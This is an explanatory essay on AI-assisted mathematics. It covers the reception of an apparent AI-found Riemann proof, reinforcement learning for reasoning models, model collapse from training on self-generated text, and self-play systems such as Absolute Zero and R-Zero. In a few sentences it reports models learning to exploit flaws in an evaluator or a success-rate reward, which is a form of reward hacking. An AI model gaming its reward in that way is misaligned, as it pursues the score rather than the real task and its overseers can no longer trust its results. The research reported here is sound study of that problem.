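The proof passes part of Gowers's test. It surprised experts, including the person who worked on it, and it is hard to see how anyone could find a 17-million-line argument by accident. It also led to a burst of activity, as the cap-set solution did. McBurnett (2026) reports in *After the heroes* that within ten days the company Axiom had extended the method to whole families of number fields, although this work still depends on three published theorems.

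It is too early to say whether the method will seem beautiful and natural. Alpöge's "what else could it be?" suggests that the length of the chain already seems natural to him, but he is hardly a neutral judge. Others would have to understand the upper limit before they could judge, and in late November Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician and leading user of Lean, said "we don't even know why the theorem is true". The proof was shortened quickly, which suggests that much of its original length was unnecessary, but a short proof can still be ugly.

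In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador is less impressed by the proof's originality. He compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching through far more moves than a person could. He notes that, as far as mathematicians can tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. To measure the proof's breadth, he divided mathematics into 35 fields and compared five proofs written in Lean. The Riemann proof covered the equivalent of 12 fields, and 29% of the links between its steps joined different fields. Both figures were the highest of the five.

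This is weak evidence for brute force. Zador, who says he is not a mathematician, let a program sort the steps by their names, and three human proofs are a small sample for comparison. A long Lean proof may also cover many fields because it has to build up background that a paper would cite. A mathematician who made unusual connections would be just as likely to draw on a wide range of fields. Terence Tao had said in March that such a problem would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had linked before, and the proof may have needed only the connection.

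The number of possible proofs also makes simple brute force an unlikely explanation. A search through hundreds of thousands of steps could not succeed without a good way to discard bad options, which is close to what Gowers calls "nose". Alpöge supplied some of that judgement by choosing the setting, but he says Claude made most of the later choices.

### A proof that nobody understands

Some critics doubt that a result like this is much of an achievement. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that proofs should be intelligible and that mathematicians should be able to share the ideas in them. A good proof lets readers see for themselves why a statement is true, so in principle they don't have to trust anyone. But a reader who can't follow 17 million lines has to trust the programs that checked them.

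De Toffoli and Duede accept that ordinary proofs have gaps and small mistakes, and a case from the same week shows how serious these can be. Alessandro Masullo, a human mathematician, had circulated a 940-page proof. According to McBurnett, about ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean. They found 293 false statements and a crucial step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself. Though written for people to read, the manuscript did not prove the theorem.

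A proof that nobody follows may still contain original ideas. If a mathematician had written the same file and died before explaining it, people would still credit her with its ideas. The critics are right that mathematics aims at understanding as well as certainty, and that such a proof provides only certainty, but the lack of understanding may be temporary. Tao argues that the most valuable part of the work is finding the right proof of a result, rather than the first one, and people and models started on that within days.

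A correct proof doesn't show whether Claude understood what it was doing, because a checker tests only the form of each step. The suggested length of the chain is better evidence, since it came from comparing two areas of mathematics. This suggests that the model was working with the plan of the proof as well as its individual lines. Whether that counts as understanding depends on how one defines the word.

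### Who asks the questions

People chose the problem in both cases. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, Häggström (2026) describes a colleague's objection that AI can't be truly creative because it has never come up with a question as great as the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström replied that this moves the goalposts, because the objection came less than a week after AI had helped to answer that question. He also pointed out that mathematicians take years to decide that a problem is great, while AI models had been able to do independent mathematical research for less than a year.

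His second reply is stronger because it shows that no AI could have passed the colleague's test yet, however good its questions were. But asking good questions is a different ability from answering them, and critics made the same complaint about BACON, whose makers supplied its questions. A fairer test, which wouldn't require a question to become famous first, would have experts rate new conjectures without knowing whether they came from people or models, as they did with research ideas, and then see which ones led to interesting work. Gowers expects AI to become good at asking interesting questions, building theories and formulating definitions soon.

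## What reinforcement learning adds to imitation

Imitation training doesn't check whether a proof is correct, so a model learns from flawed proofs just as it does from sound ones. Developers now add reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's o1, from 2024, as one of the first large-scale uses of this method for reasoning. The Chinese company DeepSeek then showed with its R1 model that developers can apply reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without first training it on example conversations. Models trained with reinforcement learning typically write out long reasoning before they answer, like the chain of thought that Shankar read in the unit distance case. These models no longer learn only by imitation, but researchers disagree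 about how much the extra training adds.

### One training step

Suppose a model is working on a competition problem whose answer is 73. In a common method called group relative policy optimisation, one training step goes as follows:

1. The model writes several solutions, for example eight.
2. A program compares each final answer with 73 and gives a score $r_i$ of 1 if it matches and 0 if it doesn't.
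3. The program measures how far each score lies from the group's average, in standard deviations:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

4. The program adjusts the weights so that the tokens of above-average solutions become more likely and those of below-average solutions less likely.

If two of the eight solutions are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right solution gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one is right, it gets +2.65, so training reinforces rare successes most strongly. If all eight are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

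Over many steps, training tries to maximise

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

where $x$ is a problem, $y$ is an attempt by the model in training, and both averages run over problems and attempts. The first part is the expected reward. The second, as in preference training, is a penalty for drifting from the starting model, in which $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_0$ are the probabilities that the current and starting models give to the attempt. If the starting model splits its probability evenly between two answers and training changes this to 90% and 10%, the average logarithm is about 0.37. The number $\beta$ sets how much this costs. The penalty is meant to stop the model from drifting into odd text that happens to exploit a flaw in the evaluator.

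Many developers leave out the penalty for moving away from the starting model. When Yue and colleagues added a small one, the model's accuracy on the first try stayed about the same, but it solved far fewer problems when given 128 tries. This is surprising, because one might expect the penalty to preserve variety in the model's answers.

According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning is limited by what the reward can identify as good, rather than by the ability of the person who wrote the examples.

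### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

Much of the hope for reinforcement learning comes from board games. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one. Its developers had first trained a network to predict moves in about 30 million positions from strong players' games. They then had the program play against versions of itself and reinforced the winning side's moves. In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo played a move that it estimated a human would choose about once in 10,000 times. The move proved strong, though commentators had wondered whether it was a mistake.

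AlphaZero followed in 2017 and used no human games, starting only from the rules and random play. At each move, a search through possible continuations improved on the network's suggestion, and training then adjusted the network so that its suggestions were closer to the moves the search chose. AlphaZero beat the strongest existing programs at Go, chess and shogi, and chess masters have since studied its unusual sacrifices.

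Go suits reinforcement learning because the rules determine who won. Even a beginner program wins half of its games when it plays against itself, so it gets useful scores from the start. By contrast, a program that typed at random would almost never prove a theorem, so it would have almost no successes to learn from.

### Better on one try, worse on many

The main evidence about language models uses pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

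$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem on 2% of attempts fails 256 times in a row with probability $0.98^{256}$, or about 0.6%. It therefore has about a 99.4% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts, although it looks incapable on a single try.

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models were better on one attempt. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the starting models caught up and usually overtook them. One of their runs trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model, on competition mathematics and tested it on other problems from the same collection:

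| Training steps | Solved on one try | Solved at least once in 256 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all of which were among the 23.

Both trends can occur together. Suppose a base model solves one problem half the time and another 2% of the time, and training raises the first rate to 95% but lowers the second to zero. The average chance of solving a problem in one try rises from 26% to 47.5%, while the average chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

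Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes the model choose good reasoning paths more often but adds no new ones. They also found that the base model gave high probabilities to the trained model's solutions, though they checked this on only two problems. By contrast, a small model trained to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions solved more problems at every number of attempts, so in this comparison imitation extended the model's range.

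*What Broke & Why* reports the same pattern in its small-scale training, where accuracy on the first try rose by about two points while the share of problems solved in 64 tries fell by about three.

### Lucky guesses and unfinished answers

A correct final answer doesn't prove that the reasoning was correct. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have about a 64% chance of including the right one. Much of the base models' success at high $k$, where they get many attempts at each problem, could therefore be luck.

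Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems by hand to check for lucky guesses. In a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model to 23. On the AIME, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. These samples are small, but the same pattern appeared in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests. Guessing therefore probably explains only part of the result.

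Another objection is that the training was too short. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026), researchers on a 2025 project called ProRL trained a model for much longer and reported that it solved problems the base model missed even after many attempts. Its successor, ProRL v2, looks less impressive in *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026), which compared 20 released models with the models they started from. Yang split each gain into three parts: finishing before the token limit, being right more often once finished, and solving problems that the starting model finished but got wrong in all eight tries. At the limit of about 8,000 tokens used to train ProRL v2, its whole gain on physics came from finishing in time.

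An answer cut off at the token limit scores zero, so training teaches models to finish within it. On physics problems where the trained models did better with about 4,000 tokens, they scored 68%, compared with 44% for the starting models. The starting models reached 80% when given about 64,000 tokens. Across all 20 comparisons between trained and starting models, newly solved problems added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four test sets. However, all the starting models had already learned to write long reasoning, and most of the 20 trained models had trained almost entirely on mathematics, so the physics tests show little about what longer training on physics could do.

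### Learning to combine known steps

Ordinary benchmarks are poor tests of new abilities because nobody knows exactly what a base model has already been trained on. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore invented names for 25 functions that change strings of letters. One function might remove the vowels, turning "banana" into "bnn", and another might add the reversed string, turning "bnn" into "bnnnnb". The researchers first trained a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on each function separately. They then trained it on problems that combined two functions, scoring its answers only as right or wrong, and tested it on problems that used functions left out of this second stage.

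Reinforcement learning on two-function problems raised accuracy on chains of three functions from 5% to about 30%, and on chains of four from 1% to 15%. Reinforcement learning on single functions left accuracy on longer chains near zero. A model that imitated its own correct solutions to the two-function problems never got above 2.6% on chains of three. On chains of five, the model trained with reinforcement learning on two-function problems led by 4 points with one attempt and by about 25 points with 1,024, the opposite of the trend Yue and colleagues had found. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the earlier models had little new to learn because they could already solve most of the test problems given enough tries.

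The skill also transferred to Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Practice on pairs of string functions raised accuracy on three-number problems from about 17% to 35%, but only in a model that had already learned Countdown's basic steps.

Part of the gain may come from undoing a habit. The model had just learned from about 116,000 answers that each used one function, and its most common mistake before the second stage was to ignore the combination. Even so, the practice taught it, without a worked example, to do something it had almost never done before.

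*Composition-RL* (2026) found a similar effect in models of several sizes trained on existing problems that were linked so that the answer to one became part of the next. After reinforcement learning on linked pairs, a model with 4 billion parameters reached 69% accuracy on chains of three problems, compared with 40% after reinforcement learning on separate problems. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the figures were 78% and 58%.

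### Shortcuts that training discovered

Abdulsalam and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on rules that replace one string with another, so that they could check every step. For example, "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a". The network then had to reduce a long string to a single letter in at most 256 tokens. On the harder problems, the ordinary steps took too many tokens, so the network needed shortcuts such as turning "bae" directly into "a".

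At the two hardest levels, the original network solved none of the 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, it could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. The researchers had generated all the training data, so they knew that it contained only single steps and that the shortcuts were new to the system. The shortcuts overtook ordinary steps only after about 12,500 rounds of training, which supports ProRL's argument that a short run can miss new abilities. The main result also held for Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, when it simplified logical circuits.

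The experiment also shows why learning from failures matters. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed, and a useless step appears in one success and five failures. A model that imitates its successes copies that step. Group relative training weights the step by +1.73 once and by −0.58 five times, for a total of about −1.2, so the step becomes less likely. In Abdulsalam and colleagues' tests, the model that imitated its successes improved faster at first but kept producing many invalid shortcuts and soon stalled.

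### Gains and losses in the same run

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve new problems even while reducing the total number it can solve. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tracked individual problems while they trained a model with 7 billion parameters. The model learned to solve some problems that the base model had missed in all 256 tries, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number that the base model could solve.

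They blame this on too much practice with problems the model can already solve. If the model solves a problem once in eight tries, its estimated chance of success on each try is 1/8, so its chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 tries (pass@256) is almost exactly 1. More training on that problem can't increase the number of problems solved in 256 tries, but it keeps narrowing the model's choices. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the data, average accuracy on two test sets rose from 37.3% to 37.7% with one try per problem, while the share of problems solved in 256 tries fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

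Chen and colleagues' remedy gives the most weight to problems with no success in eight attempts, less to those with one to three successes and none to the rest. Comparing attempts with their group's average gives no training signal when every attempt fails, so the method lowers the probability of each failed attempt, which leaves more probability for approaches the model hasn't tried. On two hard test sets, the trained model solved about as many problems within 256 tries as the base model did. On the 2025 AIME, the share solved rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, but that is only three more problems out of 30, and the answers can be guessed. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the method prevents losses than that it extends the model's range.

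### When training can find something new

The conflicting results make more sense if the outcome depends on what the model can do before reinforcement learning. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) proposes measuring how often a model produces a complete solution and how well it performs each step separately. If complete solutions already appear, reinforcement learning mostly makes them more frequent. If the model knows the steps but can't reliably combine them, reinforcement learning can teach it to do so, provided it sometimes succeeds. In tests on three small models, some could do every step reliably but still failed to improve because they never produced a complete solution. A modest amount of training on worked examples that combine the steps fixed this, and reinforcement learning then brought large gains.

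Suppose a problem requires four connections between known steps, and a model makes each one correctly 5% of the time. The model will solve the problem about once in 160,000 attempts, so training with eight attempts per problem will almost never find a solution. But if a problem requires only one connection, eight attempts will include at least one success about a third of the time. If practice on these easier problems raises the success rate to 60% per connection, the model will solve the original problem 13% of the time.

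There is much less evidence that reinforcement learning produces strategies that don't build on known ones. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a small model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards, backwards or both ways. After reinforcement learning, versions that knew one method levelled off at about 50% to 60% on harder puzzles. Those that knew both reached at least 95% because they learned which method suited which puzzle, but no new method appeared. In *OMEGA* (2025), a mathematics test with categories close to Boden's three kinds of creativity, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings where a problem needed a different strategy.

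Even the results on combination are mixed. In experiments with programs for visual puzzles, *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026) found that training on examples taught models to combine steps, and that later reinforcement learning preserved this ability but didn't deepen it. None of these experiments used a model with more than 32 billion parameters, so they can't show what much longer training does in the largest commercial systems.

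### What "already there" means

The claim that a solution was already in the base model can be true but uninformative, because a standard language model with unlimited attempts would eventually write every proof. Similarly, AlphaZero's first network could have played any legal game by chance. That random network did not already know how to play Go, even though training only changed the probabilities of moves that were available from the start.

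The contribution of reinforcement learning is best judged by whether anyone could have found the solution without it in a realistic number of attempts. Raising a solution's probability from one in a billion to one in two is still reweighting, but in Gowers's terms it reduces the hint a searcher needs by about 29 bits, compared with fewer than 5 bits for a rise from 2% to 50%. Yue and colleagues mostly found smaller changes like the second, while the shortcuts that Abdulsalam and colleagues observed may be closer to the first.

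### The case for learning from experience

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, think that imitation is nearing its limits. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they predict that a new generation of AI systems will gain superhuman abilities by learning mostly from experience. They argue, according to *Experience Is More Than Reward* (2026), that a system trained only to reproduce human knowledge can't reliably discover anything beyond it. They want systems that act in the world over long periods, observe the results and keep improving throughout their lifetimes.

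Experience can teach a model facts that are absent from its training text, but current reinforcement learning covers only part of this proposal. A model that practises separate mathematics problems and stops learning before release has no lifelong stream of experience.

Imitation also makes the rewards possible to find. A network choosing at random among 100,000 tokens would produce a particular ten-token answer about once in $10^{50}$ attempts. Yue and colleagues point out that language offers so many more possibilities than Go that training from scratch is almost hopeless, whereas a pretrained model produces enough sensible attempts for some to succeed. *Self-Improving Large Language Models via Progressive Experience Evolution* (2026) adds that even pretrained models can improve little if they start out weak, because they succeed too rarely.

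Starting from imitation can also hold a model back. Attempts far from what people write are mostly nonsense and score zero, so training tends to pull the model towards familiar approaches. AlphaZero avoided human habits by starting without them, which was possible because even random games have winners to learn from.

### The need for an evaluator

Reinforcement learning works only where something can score the attempts. A proof checker or a set of program tests can do this quickly, but many kinds of original work have no such check. In Si and colleagues' experiment, people spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each research idea. One of Yue and colleagues' training steps used 128 problems with eight attempts each, or 1,024 attempts. Scoring 1,024 research ideas by having people carry them out would take more than 105,000 hours at the same average.

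Predicting an experiment's result takes fewer resources than running it. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes a system that learns to propose better ways of training language models, while a second model estimates how much each proposal would help. The developers run some of the experiments and use the results to correct the estimates. The danger is that training favours proposals whose estimates are too high, including bad ones.

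Scoring a question is harder still, because mathematicians can take years to decide that one is great.

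## What happens when a model trains on its own output

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, but an evaluator determines which ones to reinforce. Without an evaluator, a model that trains on everything it writes learns to imitate itself, including its mistakes. Whether the model gets worse with repeated training, as many people expect, depends on whether the original data is kept and whether anything separates good output from bad.

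### Copying a bell curve

The simplest example of model collapse uses a bell curve instead of a language model:

1. Draw $n$ samples from a bell curve.
2. Fit a new bell curve to them by calculating their average and their variance, which is the average squared distance from that average.
3. Throw the samples away, draw $n$ new ones from the fitted curve, and repeat.

The fitted curve is usually slightly too narrow, because step 2 measures distances from the samples' own average, which is closer to them than the true centre is. If the original variance is $\sigma_0^2$, the expected variance after $k$ rounds is

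$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^k \sigma_0^2$$

With 100 samples per round, about 37% of the variance is left after 100 rounds and less than 1% after 500. These are averages over many runs, and a few runs with large variances pull them up. A typical run has only about 13% left after 100 rounds.

Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ in step 2 corrects the bias, so the expected variance stays constant. But *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proves that the variance still shrinks to zero in the long run. To see why, suppose each round multiplies the variance by either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal chances. The average multiplier is 1, but one round of each leaves only 75% of the variance. The variance therefore shrinks in most runs, while a few runs with very large variance keep the average up.

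Rare words disappear in a similar way. Suppose a model only counts words, and a certain word makes up one in every 10,000 words of its training text. If the model writes a new text of 10,000 words, that text will lack the word about 37% of the time, and a model trained only on that text will then never use it.

Model collapse can take a long time. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, proved that a word that occurs $m$ times in the original text survives $k$ rounds of training with a probability of at least $1 - e^{-m/k}$. Over 100 rounds, that guarantees a 99.99% chance of survival for a word that occurs 1,000 times, but only 9.5% for one that occurs 10 times. Unusual material therefore disappears first, which matters a great deal for originality.

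### Language models trained on their predecessors' text

Shumailov and colleagues also tested a language model, Meta's OPT-125m, tiny by current standards. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, had it write a dataset of the same size, fine-tuned the next model on that dataset, and repeated this for nine generations. They measured each model's average perplexity on real articles, where a lower figure means better predictions.

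Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. When later generations were trained only on machine-written text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When their training data also included a random tenth of the original articles, performance fell only slightly. In one example, the ninth-generation model continued a passage about medieval church towers by listing jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

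The experiment became the best-known evidence that AI would decay as machine-written text filled the web. But its conditions were harsh, because each generation's text replaced most or all of the previous data and nobody removed the bad passages. It also used a generation method that favours the most likely continuations, which probably sped up the loss of variety.

### Keeping the old data

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories, then trained new models on the stories those models generated. The loss on held-out stories rose every time when each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old ones.

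They explain the difference with linear regression, which fits straight-line relationships to noisy data. Suppose each round adds $T$ data points with $d$ inputs each and noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The expected errors after $n$ rounds are

$$E_{\text{replace}} = c\,n, \qquad E_{\text{add}} = c\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} \le c\,\frac{\pi^2}{6}, \qquad c = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}$$

When data accumulates, round $i$ supplies $1/i$ of the total, so its noise adds only $1/i^2$ as much to the squared error. Generating more data each round but discarding the old data gives an error in between. The table shows the error as a multiple of the first model's.

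| Rounds | Replace the data | Replace it with a growing machine-made set | Add to the old data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| No limit | grows forever | grows forever | 1.64 |

Collapse is therefore not inevitable, and *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) notes that many other studies have found the same benefit from keeping the original data. In the regression model, the error stays bounded, but every round of self-made data still makes the result slightly worse than the original data alone.

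Accumulation also worked less well for images. A series of face generators slowly got worse even when the old pictures stayed in the training set, and they stopped producing details such as glasses. The language experiments may understate this problem because they used children's stories, which contain few rare facts that a model could lose.

### When a learner can't tell its own words from the world's

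In Kleinberg and Mullainathan's game, an adversary shows a learner genuine strings from an unknown language $K$, and the learner must produce valid new ones. *Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, March 2026) also lets the adversary show the learner's own earlier outputs, including invalid ones, without marking them as outputs.

The learner can still succeed for any numbered list of candidate languages, as long as every string of $K$ eventually appears. Racca and colleagues' algorithm keeps a record of its own output and ignores those strings when they come back. It also avoids outputting certain strings that would distinguish one candidate from another, so if one of them appears, it must be genuine.

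Replay also does no harm if the same number of different examples is enough for every language on the list. It can cause failures if the number depends on $K$ and the learner must still succeed after any set of that many examples. Suppose the learner sees the numbers 1 to 5, and after that only its own outputs. If $K$ is all the positive whole numbers, it should continue with 6, 7 and 8. If $K$ is 1 to 5 together with zero and all the negative numbers, it should continue with 0, −1 and −2. Seeing a 6 would show that $K$ is the positive whole numbers, but only if the learner could rule out that the 6 was its own output.

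The problem is worse when the learner has to release a whole language each time, as a company does when it releases a model anyone can use to produce text. The adversary can then show the learner any string from any language it has released. Racca and colleagues constructed a list of only four candidate languages on which every learner fails, because the learner can't tell which of two strings is real and which came from its own release.

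This supports the common practice of recording where text came from. However, the theorem covers only exact copies, while people edit and paraphrase machine-written text before they post it. It also does not cover variety, and a learner that holds back informative strings to stay safe may produce a narrower range of text.

### Judging better than writing

Keeping the original data prevents decay, but a model needs something else to improve. One way is to write many answers, keep the good ones and train on those. Suppose a share $p$ of the answers is right, and a filter accepts a right answer with probability $a$ and a wrong one with probability $b$. The share of right answers among those it accepts is

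$$\frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}$$

If 30% of a model's answers are right, different filters give these results:

| Filter | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share right after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 30% |
| Weak judge | 53% | 47% | 33% |
| Good judge | 90% | 10% | 79% |
| Perfect checker | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The generation-verification gap is how much better a model's output is after filtering than before. It is 49 percentage points for the good judge and 3 for the weak one. If the filter accepts right and wrong answers equally often, the gap is zero and the model learns nothing about which answers are right.

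The gap is largest where checking is mechanical. Multiplying Cole's two factors of $2^{67}-1$ takes minutes by hand, while finding them reportedly took him "three years of Sundays". Proof checkers and program tests rely on the same difference. The gap nearly vanishes for research ideas, where the best automatic judge in Si and colleagues' first study separated good from bad only 53% of the time. The gap can even be negative. A judge that prefers a model's own output to better human work, as Epoch AI observed, would discard the better work.

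A model can also judge its own answers by majority vote, treating the most common one as correct. This works if its wrong answers differ from one another. If 4 of 10 answers are "12" and the other 6 are all different, "12" is probably right. But if 6 of the 10 are the same wrong answer, training rewards that answer and makes it more common.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) found that, on three benchmarks, training on majority votes at first matched or beat training on the true answers. Training later collapsed in every setting tested, and extensive tuning did not prevent this. *RESTRAIN* (2025) reports a related failure in a method that learns from all of a model's answers, not only the most common one. Training collapsed quickly unless the rare answers, which are usually wrong, were given less weight.

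Using another language model as the judge doesn't automatically solve this, because the judge's competence limits the rewards, as the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) points out.

### Absolute Zero: problems that Python can check

In self-play, a model learns from games or tasks against itself. SPIN, an early version for language models, trains each model against its previous version. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, this method provably converges to the distribution of its training data, so at best the model becomes a perfect imitator. Later systems have the model set its own problems in an attempt to go further.

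In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) used one model both to write programming puzzles and to solve them. Each puzzle involves a program, an input and an output. For example, a program might double every number in a list and add up the results, turning [1, 2, 3] into 12. The model may have to predict the output, find any input that produces 12, such as [1, 2, 3] or [6], or write a program that fits several inputs and outputs.

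One round of training works like this:

1. The model reads a few of its earlier puzzles and writes new ones that should differ from them.
2. Python runs each program. The system discards programs that crash, use unsafe functions or give different results when run twice.
3. The model tries to solve the remaining puzzles several times, and Python checks its answers.
4. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for correct solutions and for puzzles of suitable difficulty.

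If the model solves a puzzle on a share $s$ of its attempts, the reward for setting it is

$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A puzzle the model solves one time in ten scores 0.9, one it solves nine times in ten scores 0.1, and an impossible puzzle scores 0.

Zhao and colleagues supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged. After training, a 7-billion-parameter coding model improved from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics tests and from 56.6% to 61.6% on programming tests. Its overall average was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable model trained on problems collected by people.

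The gain in mathematics is striking because the model practised only on code. But "zero data" means only that the model was given no practice problems. The starting model had already learned from an enormous amount of text and code, and the results depended heavily on which starting model was used. Code models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points overall, while Llama 3.1 8B gained only 3.2.

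### R-Zero: problems without a checker

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) removes the outside checker. It starts with two copies of one model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers them. In each round, the Challenger writes 8,000 questions and the Solver answers each one ten times. The most common answer to each question is treated as correct. The Solver then trains only on questions where between three and seven of its ten answers matched that answer.

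If $q$ is the share of answers that agree, the Challenger's reward is

$$r = 1 - 2\left|q - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. The reward is 1 when half of the answers agree, 0.4 when 80% do and 0 when all do. Questions in the middle are the most useful for training because they produce both successes and failures.

The penalty for repetition matters because models without outside input tend to narrow their subject matter. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* notes that when models converse with themselves for many turns, they drift into the same patterns whatever the starting topic. In R-Zero, removing the penalty lowered the average mathematics score from 49.1 to 45.8.

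After three rounds, a model with 4 billion parameters had gained 6.5 points on mathematics tests. Its score on general reasoning tests rose from 26.3 to 31.2, but reached only 26.7 without the agreement filter, which discards questions on which the Solver's answers vary too much. Many of those questions are ambiguous or have no proper answer.

### Why the gains level off

R-Zero's improvement did not last. Its smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after one round and then got worse. The 4-billion-parameter model improved for three rounds before declining. Absolute Zero's smallest model also seemed to level off on tests similar to its training puzzles, while the larger ones were still improving after 200 training steps.

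One cause in R-Zero is that the official answers the Solver learns from become less reliable as the questions get harder. VentureBeat reports that their accuracy fell from 79% in the first round to 63% by the third. The Challenger's reward makes this worse because it favours questions that split the Solver's votes, and a question can do that by being confusing rather than hard.

Checking answers with Python catches errors but doesn't stop the model from posing pointless questions. A puzzle that multiplies several long numbers and keeps only the last few digits may have the right success rate and still teach the model almost nothing. According to *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), self-play stalls mainly because the problem-setter learns to exploit a reward based only on success rates, and its problems become artificially complex.

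That paper also proposes a good way to measure a plateau, which is to fix a set of hard problems in advance and count how many the model can solve as self-play continues. The model's success on its own problems is a poor measure, because those problems change as it trains.

*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) likewise reports that such loops often stall or collapse after a few rounds. It argues that new data helps a model only if it contains patterns a model of that size can learn, so a system should seek outside material suited to its current ability.

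Larger models kept improving for longer in R-Zero, but neither of the two original projects used a model with more than 14 billion parameters. Their results therefore don't show how long the largest commercial models could keep improving this way.

### What has to come from outside

Most successors add something the original loop lacked. *Agent0* argues that a model's existing abilities usually limit earlier self-play systems, and it lets the solver use software tools. *Dr. Zero* (2026) has a model write and answer questions using a search engine. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes others, including R-Few, which uses some labelled examples, and SPICE, which draws its questions and answers from documents.

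DARC, also described there, shows how a model can usefully teach itself. The teacher and the student have the same weights, but only the teacher can read the document a question came from. This access creates the generation-verification gap, because it lets the teacher judge answers better than the student can write them, even though neither is more capable.

*J-Zero* (2026) instead adds a judge that develops alongside the problem-setter and the solver, and uses no outside data. By the earlier arithmetic, this can help only to the extent that the judge's verdicts are more reliable than the solver's answers.

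The outside help that the loop needs depends on the subject. For mathematics and programming, it may need no new facts. In Absolute Zero, Python correctly carries out calculations that the model might get wrong, but the results follow entirely from the program and its input. A small, fixed checker can mark any number of new problems, just as the same rules of Go were enough to score every game AlphaZero played. For questions about the world, such as whether a drug works, the loop also needs evidence from documents, measurements or people's reports.

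The loop also needs an outside test to show when it has stopped working, because agreement among a model's answers can keep rising while the answers get worse. Huang and colleagues had to test their 4-billion-parameter model on problems whose answers didn't come from the model to see that it peaked after three rounds.

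## Evolutionary search and open-ended learning

A language model can help find something new without any change to its weights. In evolutionary search, it repeatedly rewrites a computer program while an evaluator keeps the versions that score best. This method has produced mathematical objects that nobody had found before, but people set the goal each time. Research on open-ended learning aims to build systems that keep finding new and worthwhile goals by themselves.

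### FunSearch and the cap set

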